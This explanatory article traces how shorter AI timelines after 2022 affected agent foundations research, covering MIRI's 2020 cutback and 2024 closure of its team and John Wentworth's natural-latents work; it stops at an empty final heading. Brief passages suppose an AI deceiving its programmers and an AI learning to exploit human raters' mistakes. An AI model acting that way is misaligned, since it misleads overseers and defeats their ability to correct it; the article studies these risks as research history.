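# Short AI timelines after 2022 and foundational research on agency

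## What foundational agency research is, and how timeline estimates changed

Agent foundations is a field of AI safety research that seeks to describe mathematically how agents reason, choose, hold goals and exist inside the world they act on. An agent is anything that picks actions to bring about outcomes, such as a person, a chess program or a future machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out a programme for this research in December 2014 and later named the field. According to a 2016 note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute added "agent foundations" to the title of its main paper to distinguish this agenda from a second one it was about to start.

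The practical aim of foundational agency research is to make it possible to build powerful AI that does what people want. Researchers expected this to take many years, and for most of the 2010s they seemed to have enough time. After 2022, capable language models led many people to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as capable people can.

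### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the central difficulty. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function, a fixed rule that turns each sequence of button presses into a sequence of images. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. To play well, he only has to compare the possible inputs and choose the one that scores highest. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

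Theorists understand agents like Alexei well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent of this kind. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all of them. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI, so the theory only works for an agent with more computing power than the world it studies.

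Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a set of complete hypotheses and eliminates those that the evidence refutes, so Emmy has nothing to start from. Her own decision is also a fact about the world. She will take only one action, and it is unclear what it means to compare that action with others that never happen.

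The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can fail. A program must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Its only goal is money, and it can inspect its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Suppose P has a proof. The program will find it and take the five, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the ten and a conditional with a false premise counts as true in logic. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also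 prove P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five, and it will always do so given enough time to search. Using probabilities instead of proofs creates a different problem. An agent certain that it will not take the ten gives that action probability zero, so the standard formula for the action's expected result divides zero by zero.

The puzzle exposes a gap in the theory, because "choose the action with the best consequences" stops being a usable definition once an agent can know its own behaviour. It isn't a forecast of how machines will behave, since people take the ten without difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant treat decision-making as one of four such gaps. The other three are missing theories of world-models small enough to fit inside the agent, of how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself, and of how to stop an agent's internal searches from producing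 sub-agents with goals of their own.

### Why have the theory first?

In MIRI's founding agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that some of this understanding has to exist before anyone builds a machine smarter than people. Their analogy is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, in a careful essay, that no mechanism could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards. Nobody can build the full tree. The idea still tells a programmer what a practical shortcut is approximating, and therefore what would justify confidence in it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same thing for general intelligence. (The step from Poe to Shannon took 114 years, a point on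 which they do not dwell.)

They think testing alone would not be enough. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by variation and selection, had to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. A machine smarter than its designers could find stranger solutions, so the designers need to know why it should keep behaving well outside the test.

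Soares and Fallenstein also explained why people could not leave the problem to later AI systems. They expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the work, provided people could trust the results. But a machine that has reasons to deceive its programmers cannot safely be asked to design one that doesn't. Delegation also requires a clear statement of the task. Someone who understands Bayesian inference could ask a machine for better approximations to it, but someone without probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and would struggle to judge the answer.

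The argument makes a stronger case that foundational research is useful than that it is necessary. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has often come before theory, and that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to create superintelligence. They claimed only that people would be unlikely to align a system built that way. The claim concerned machines that did not yet exist, and they supported it mostly by analogy.

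### Why the work is slow

The 2014 agenda gives no completion date. Its authors thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades off, and they expected their research to help whether such AI came in ten years or a hundred. They were unsure that anyone could fully solve the problems. Much of the work is turning a philosophical question into a mathematical one without leaving anything out, and people have far less practice at that than at turning mathematics into engineering.

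Soares later gave a more specific reason to expect a long wait: the scarce resource is serial time, meaning research time that adding people cannot shorten. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can divide 900 of them. The other 100 come in four blocks of 25 years, and each step in a block depends on the one before it. Four people could work on the blocks in parallel, but hiring more people would not finish them in under 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the work is done with a year to spare. If AGI arrives two years sooner, the work is not done in time, even if the other 900 person-years were already done.

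Soares made up these numbers for illustration and says his real picture is more complicated. His historical examples are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The discussion thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes both and asks how to divide such work among many people, while conceding that this could seem impossible. Even where the work can be divided, hiring may not help much, because talented newcomers tend to start new research directions instead of speeding up existing ones.

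### Timelines against research horizons

AI timelines are estimates of when AI of a stated ability will arrive, and are best given as probability distributions. A research horizon is the time a line of research needs before anyone can use its results. Short timelines put pressure on agent foundations because work that finishes after AGI arrives cannot shape it directly. A theorist with a ten-year horizon therefore needs to know how likely AGI is to take longer than ten years, and that likelihood has been falling.

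Soares and Fallenstein's phrase "decades away" reflected ordinary expert opinion. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

The research group AI Impacts then ran a longer series of surveys, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) extends to 2023. AI Impacts asked published AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey (first published as 2059, before AI Impacts corrected its data processing) and 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

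The forecast for automating every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, which is a striking change, but these surveys are imprecise. In 2023, the forecast for automating every occupation was 2116, almost 70 years later than for every task, though the two sound like nearly the same event. The forecast for tasks also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named the year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. The overall shift toward earlier dates is harder to dismiss, because even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, and the date for occupations had also moved earlier, from 2164.

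Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had shortened her estimates before ChatGPT existed. She forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution, which would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In 2020, her median estimate was 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, August 2022) gives a median of 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 15% by 2030.

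Cotra's most important reason was that she now thought automating AI research would be enough, whereas she had earlier pictured AI that could automate science in general. A field that needed ten more years to build an AI scientist would need about one if AI made it ten times faster. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from a change in what someone has to build first, not from new evidence about the speed of progress. But she had new evidence too. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. She also warned that most people around her believed in short timelines and that she rarely heard criticism from people who disagreed.

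The revision lowered the chance of finishing before transformative AI more for some research projects than for others. On Cotra's 2020 estimates, a project due to finish in 2036 had an 85% chance of finishing first, which fell to 65% on her 2022 estimates. For a project due to finish in 2050, the chance fell only from 50% to 40%. The median alone doesn't show these differences. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported the revision, and a reader suggested adding the 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 to the title so that nobody would think all was well until 2040.

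### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The estimates now differ much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

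A report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, moved them most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors take this to mean that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance.

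These forecasts can change substantially within a year. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. The November forecast relies heavily on one estimate, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

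The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel polled between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047 under the same assumption. Without that assumption, the date by which experts would give AGI a 50% chance must be somewhat later than 2050.

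The two groups are forecasting different milestones. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to be on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half the panel has to agree that it exists. These last three conditions make the panel's date later. But the AI Futures Project's top-expert milestone requires greater ability, and its forecasters still expect it about two decades earlier. Most of that gap comes from the groups' disagreement about how fast AI is advancing rather than from their definitions.

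Recent experience partly supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. The panel also answered months before METR's report. But these near-term results cannot show whether a date in the 2040s is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected reactions to METR's report. Many people were sceptical, but others, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now expect very rapid progress very soon.

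For a theorist deciding whether to begin a long project, the choice between these forecasts is close to decisive. A ten-year project begun in 2026 would end in 2036. On the panel's figures, the chance of AGI arriving before then is less than about one in five. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that AI will probably have surpassed human AI researchers about nine years before the theorist finishes. The same forecasters are calling for a pause in frontier development, which would recover some of those nine years.

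People working on agent foundations have responded to shorter timelines in four ways. Some stopped, as MIRI did when it turned to policy and public outreach (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). Some redesigned their research to go faster, keeping only as much theory as a short deadline allows. Others turned to more immediate problems, or to preparing unfinished theory for AI researchers to take over. Some continued with their long-term research.

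## MIRI ends its agent foundations programme

MIRI gave up its own research on agency in two steps. In December 2020 it cut back a set of largely secret projects it had begun in 2017. In June 2024 it parted with its agent foundations team, which had kept working on the older questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two decisions, so it could have influenced only the second.

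### Shorter timelines in 2017

MIRI had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2016 it added a second agenda, on aligning machine-learning systems (making them pursue what people want). MIRI explained in a discussion of its fundraising that this agenda assumed AGI might come soon and might be built with methods no more principled than those in use at the time.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the institute's senior staff now thought short timelines more likely. Money and talent were flowing into AI, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual advance. The change was modest, and MIRI's researchers still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035. But they adjusted their priorities, because less time meant that fewer lines of research could pay off before AGI arrived.

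The older research was still making progress at this point, by MIRI's own assessment. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, forecast each year's progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and scored it afterwards. Work on logical uncertainty, and on how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, against forecasts of 3 for 2015 and 5 for 2016. Work on how an agent can trust a smarter successor scored 3 and then 4, against forecasts of 3 and 1. Work on error tolerance, meaning designs that stay safe when their makers get something wrong, scored only 1 in both years, against forecasts of 3. Overall, the scores don't suggest that MIRI was losing faith in agent foundations.

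MIRI then added projects that were better suited to experiments in code. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), agent foundations remained "a major focus" alongside them.

### The 2020 cutback

The new projects sought foundations for AI that people could align and that didn't rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments by which modern neural networks learn. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of how they carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

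MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) attributes the cutback only to the projects having made less concrete progress than expected. Soares's longer account adds that the alignment problem looked hard and that AGI might not be far off. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that it was better to abandon a project moving too slowly to meet it.

These reasons are hard to separate because each affects whether research is "too slow". Research finishes in time only if the remaining work, divided by the speed of progress, is less than the time left. Poor results lower the estimate of speed, a harder problem increases the work, and shorter timelines reduce the time. Soares cited all three without giving figures, so an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered. The announcement does show that MIRI was already judging research against an AGI deadline two years before ChatGPT.

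MIRI's secrecy may have contributed to the slow progress that led it to abandon the new projects. The institute kept them secret partly to avoid giving AI developers ideas that would bring AGI closer. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the agent foundations team, later criticised this policy in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and his impression was that this slows it significantly. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

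MIRI kept its agent foundations programme through the cutback, and the programme included the public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. Over the next two years, MIRI kept the team the same size and did not try to expand it.

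### "Death with dignity"

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, in a post that was partly an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. His pessimism was sincere. He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that nobody else would solve it in time, and that people should judge their projects by how much "dignity" they added.

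Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the log odds are log₂(p/(1−p)). When p is small, doubling it adds about one unit, whether it rises from 1% to 2% or from 0.001% to 0.002%. Yudkowsky wasn't telling researchers to stop. The measure lets them rank projects that will all probably fail, which gives a pessimist a reason to keep working.

Not everyone at MIRI shared his outlook. In a survey about a year earlier, only five of its researchers had responded, and they put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Researchers also remained free to choose their own directions. But by mid-2022 Soares and Yudkowsky had stopped working on alignment themselves. A colleague explained that the two thought MIRI's research had produced results too slowly, given how soon they expected AGI.

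### The argument from serial time

In *A note about differential technological development*, also from 2022, Soares explained why calendar years mattered so much. He was arguing against researchers who defend making AI more capable by saying that their work advances alignment even more.

Soares starts by observing that some alignment research is easy to share out. A thousand people can study an existing AI's behaviour at the same time, for example, but finding the right concepts is harder to share and takes serial time. He thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation knows the subject well enough to see the problem and is young enough to find another way of looking at it.

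Capabilities research reduces this time by bringing AGI closer. It also provides better systems to study and, as the danger becomes obvious, attracts more money and scientists. These mainly speed up work that people can already do in parallel. If missing concepts are holding alignment back, this is a bad trade even when it leads to a great deal of other research. For the same reason, Soares doesn't expect a last-minute rush of talent to solve alignment in time. A field that has to replace its concepts three times is unlikely to do so in five years, however many people join.

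This argument implies that conceptual work such as agent foundations is the most valuable thing a researcher can do while enough time remains, but the first to lose its value when too little is left, because a half-finished theory may be no use to the people building AGI. Soares called agent foundations neglected and wanted far more people to try it, though he guessed that it wouldn't work.

One of several objections from readers was that alignment may not need a comprehensive theory. Rough practical know-how might be enough to align AI of about human ability, which could then help align its successors. This requires AI to improve gradually, with alignment staying ahead at every step. A defender of Soares answered that MIRI was not asking for perfection either. Yudkowsky had written that he would accept an AGI that performed one decisive engineering feat with less than a 50% chance of killing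 more than a billion people. The two sides therefore disagree about whether practical know-how could meet even that standard.

Another reader pointed out that engineering speeds up enormously in wartime, when governments put more people on it. The reply was that alignment hasn't reached the engineering stage, because nobody yet knows how to do it even in principle, and that large teams will become useful once somebody does. A subtler objection was that to favour serial work, people have to know which work is serial and which of it matters, and they may learn this only from the kind of research that Soares ranks lower.

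The length of the serial steps is also open to doubt. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argued that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did for Newton and Darwin, and for Einstein in the year he published special relativity. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of whom started from similar assumptions. Their failure is weak evidence that the problem needs decades. Soares's own example, general relativity, took what he calls "a handful of years", well under the 25 years he gave each serial step in a hypothetical case. But both sides choose their examples from famous successes, which are little evidence of how long a typical hard problem takes.

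The strongest objection to the argument is that AI could help with the research. A serial step that would take people 25 years would take much less time for an AI that could do conceptual work at many times human speed. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this in 2014, warning that people can't safely delegate alignment to a machine they have no reason to trust. The objection therefore succeeds only if rough practical methods can produce AI researchers that are both capable and honest.

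### The turn to outreach

In 2023 MIRI began to prioritise policy and communications over research. Its main objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in the January 2024 strategy update.

Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope of persuading governments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, contributed to both shifts. Some of the staff found them more impressive than expected, and they made it seem more plausible that people could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public and policymakers also took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week.

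That same year, Yudkowsky told a TED audience that he had tried to start the field early so that people would be in less of a rush later. He said, "I consider myself to have failed" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a dissent included in the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted the institute to draw on its experience in agent foundations to produce theory that regulators could use, for instance in setting safety standards.

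### The team leaves

In April 2024 Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, wrote that the institute was still supporting various technical research programmes. The future of the agent foundations team was already in question. Demski later recalled that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter of 14 June that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI praised some of the team's research as "stellar" and described the move as a parting of ways. Demski, who lost his job, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

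MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or offering it fiscal sponsorship, in which the team would have run itself and raised its own money while MIRI provided a legal home. It rejected both options. Lack of funds doesn't explain why, since in December 2024 MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

The researchers found it harder to raise money. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the move, but after talking to them came to think they would be better off outside an organisation with so little hope in their work. Several former members then applied for funding through a new body called AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. AFFINE received only relatively small amounts, and they kept applying separately.

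### How much language models explain

Language models explain the end of the agent foundations team much better than they explain the cutback of 2020. MIRI blamed that cutback on slow progress and a deadline. It didn't mention any language model, though OpenAI's GPT-3 had been out for six months and may have had some influence. Soares and Yudkowsky had also stopped their own alignment research before ChatGPT appeared.

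Even in 2023, MIRI treated the new models as adding to a belief it already held. "We already had short timelines," Bourgon wrote. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made only some of the staff more pessimistic. Still, expectations had changed a lot since 2017. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers gave a date for AGI, and the median was nine years away, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years.

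MIRI gave rapid progress in AI as its reason for ending its agent foundations programme, and language models account for much of that progress. Language models also created the public alarm that made outreach look worthwhile. Without them, MIRI might have kept funding a small theory team because it had no better option, as it did in 2021 and 2022.

### What a halt would change

A halt to AI development would give slow theoretical research the time that Soares thought it lacked. If AGI is nine years away, research that takes 25 years can finish first only if a halt lasts at least 16 years. One might therefore expect an institute campaigning for a long halt to keep its theorists. When MIRI (2024) posted its June newsletter on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader asked why the institute hadn't kept its theorists, arguing that the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something.

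MIRI accepts part of this reasoning. In the 2024 strategy update, Bourgon wrote that the institute had become more pessimistic about technical research succeeding if policy did not give the field more time, which implies better prospects if policy does. Rob Bensinger, who answered the reader for MIRI, said that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would produce results only after a pause. But its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, although Bensinger thought it was better that the work existed.

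His answer means that short timelines can't be the whole explanation. If time had been the only obstacle, MIRI could have kept the team in case its policy efforts succeeded, though it might still have decided against this because it considered success very unlikely. But its two leading researchers, Soares and Yudkowsky, also doubted that people would solve the problem with more time. They believe that humanity should first make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people. Yudkowsky has summed up his advice as "back off and augment", and has rejected backing off to solve the problem "with a clever theory".

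### Verdicts since 2024

In December 2024 MIRI wrote that alignment research elsewhere, as well as its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It continued to support some of this research.

A year later Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, gave a more favourable assessment in a discussion under the institute's 2025 fundraising appeal. When a potential donor asked which past projects had succeeded, he called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He wrote that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. He also defended an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing.

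Sabien's praise is compatible with the decision to close the team. He credited the team with influencing other researchers, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky had wanted results before AGI arrived that would help people align it. Sabien said donations had more recently paid for MIRI's technical governance team, which studies how governments could regulate AI, and for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He described alignment research as past work, and said that MIRI's next projects would be unlike anything it had tried before.

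## John Wentworth's yearly plans, 2021 to 2025

John Wentworth, a grant-funded alignment researcher, faced much the same forecasts as MIRI's leaders but drew the opposite conclusion. Every year since 2021 he has published a plan for solving alignment, often with dates and probabilities. He has since lowered his estimate of the odds of success and stopped expecting much help from the rest of the field, but he has kept working on the same kind of theory.

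### The plan in 2021

The main steps in Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) were to sort out people's basic confusions about what agents are, and then to build an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them. He gave this a better than 50% chance of working before AGI killed everyone. His median estimate, which he called a gut feeling, was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

In *The Plan - 2022 Update*, Wentworth revealed that his private estimate had been more hopeful than his public odds, which allowed for the usual overoptimism and for bad surprises. Going by his rate of progress, he had expected to need about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five for the theory-practice gap, the work of turning a theory into a method that works on real systems. He would then have finished around 2029, two to seven years before his median date for AGI.

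Wentworth expected to move faster than MIRI because he was asking a different question. MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AGI with some desirable property, and often imagined one that reasons by proving theorems. Wentworth wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria, markets and neural networks. He thought this broader theory would be easier to find because researchers could check their ideas against agents that already exist. For example, MIRI had studied agents that build copies of themselves by asking what one proof system can prove about another. Wentworth saw the same problem as the simplest case of evolution, and thought a theorist could add mutation and compare the result with biology. One reader replied that the two targets were fairly close, so MIRI's lack of progress should lower Wentworth's hopes at least as much as if MIRI had worked on exactly his problem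 for half as long.

Wentworth also thought that timelines hardly mattered. He would change strategy only if AGI were 18 to 24 months away, the time he allowed for putting together the best alignment method that existing theory could support. He expected this to take less than a year but added a margin. Until then, he thought that working on understanding was a far better use of time than anything else, and that trial and error could not replace it, because engineers cannot tell whether a change is an improvement until they know what they are trying to achieve.

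Wentworth and Soares disagree about how useful an unfinished theory is. By Soares's argument from serial time, theory that comes too late may be of no use to the people building AGI. Wentworth thinks partial progress is useful immediately. If he had learned in 2021 that AGI was two years off, he would have spent a few months making his algorithms efficient and then applied them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He thinks a theorist who runs out of time has still helped if the theory produces usable tools before it is complete. His later attempts to build such tools are therefore the best test of his position.

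### Natural abstraction and natural latents

Most of Wentworth's work concerns natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would form from the same environment because of its structure. If "tree" and "person" are natural abstractions, an AI will probably have them too, and people could look for them inside it.

His standard example, set out in *The Plan - 2025 Update*, is a gas in a box. The molecules move chaotically, and every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty about a real gas, so its detailed knowledge would soon be useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box would still help. Any mind, however it works, has to rely on these quantities to predict the gas.

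Wentworth and his research partner, David Lorell, formalize this idea in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain its observations. For two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

The first condition is mediation. Once you know Λ, the state of one part tells you nothing more about the other:

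P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part is enough by itself to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Every chunk has the same temperature, so you can measure it in any of them. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact positions and speeds in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in a distant one. For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell relax redundancy to H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, which means that at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after you have seen either part.

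These conditions matter because of a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. According to the theorem, Alice can be sure of working out the value of her latent from any latent Bob might use if and only if her latent is natural.

In the proof, Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Alice can read her latent off either part, so it is information that the two parts share, and Bob's latent must contain it. A natural latent is therefore enough for Alice's guarantee. It is also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and both trivially satisfy mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

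The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the majority side, the one that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. On average, the second batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

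Natural latents do not always exist, and the guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. The theorem doesn't show that real neural networks use natural latents, although Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that efficient systems would tend to. As evidence that minds converge on shared concepts, they cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which suggests that different modern networks form similar internal representations. But those networks learned from photographs, text and code that people had made, so their shared training data might explain the similarity.

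Everyday concepts are harder to describe as natural latents than temperature is. The introductory post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent across individual dogs. A reader objected that this is harder to do for a single dog and its atoms, because no one atom shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. The reply conceded that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. A looser condition, that people could recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms, seemed closer, but the obvious way of writing it down had failed on contrived counterexamples. Another reader pointed out that "seems good but is actually bad" may be just as natural a concept as "good". If so, someone searching an AI for the concept of goodness could easily pick the wrong one.

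### Why he puts abstraction first

In *The Plan - 2023 Version*, Wentworth calls his plan one path among many and does not expect events to follow it exactly. He works on "robust bottlenecks", meaning problems that block many different plans. He reasons that a problem blocking most of the plans he can think of probably also blocks those he hasn't thought of. He compares this to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. Someone trying this could not have known which design would succeed, but almost any design would have required quick prototypes and ways to see the electric fields inside a material.

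Wentworth thinks abstraction is a bottleneck of this kind. In interpretability, researchers often decide in advance that single neurons, or directions in a network's activity, stand for concepts. They then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. He thinks they chose units that were easy to measure, and that a theory of abstraction should let them identify the units the network itself uses.

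The same difficulty arises in the study of agents that are part of the world they act in. To define a bacterium that copies itself, a theorist must first say what makes one thing a copy of another, and Wentworth guesses that this is about 80% of the problem. The difficulty also arises with human values. A person who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, but "tree" is a concept in the person's head, and nobody has a general method for connecting such concepts to the things they refer to.

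After a conversation with Yudkowsky in 2022, Wentworth decided that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might be a better early goal than learning all of human values. His daily research did not change, because he needed to understand abstraction for either goal.

But this bottleneck is common only to the plans Wentworth takes seriously. One plan that needs no theory of abstraction is to reward an AI for good behaviour, fix problems as they appear and hope that it picks up human concepts along the way. Wentworth gives this about a 10% chance of working. He expects the AI to learn the concepts, but he thinks human raters make systematic mistakes, which an AI trained on their ratings would learn to exploit. Someone who gave the plan a 60% chance would have much less reason to study natural abstraction. Many people at AI companies are in effect relying on a similar plan.

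### Theory moves faster than practice

On 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wentworth wrote that his plan was on schedule or slightly ahead. He estimated that seven years remained. He was encouraged that other theorists, including Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at roughly the same problem by different routes, and that interpretability was growing quickly. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

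His experiments were going less well. In 2021 he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022, but he wrote in the 2022 update that this "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had mostly failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that switch on and off, though a narrower experiment on an image-generating network had worked well. He had also lost time to conferences and to training new researchers.

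Wentworth noticed that theory was running ahead of expectations while practice was falling behind. He wrote that this could be a sign of theory losing touch with reality, but that the gap was still too small to worry him much.

### The image editor

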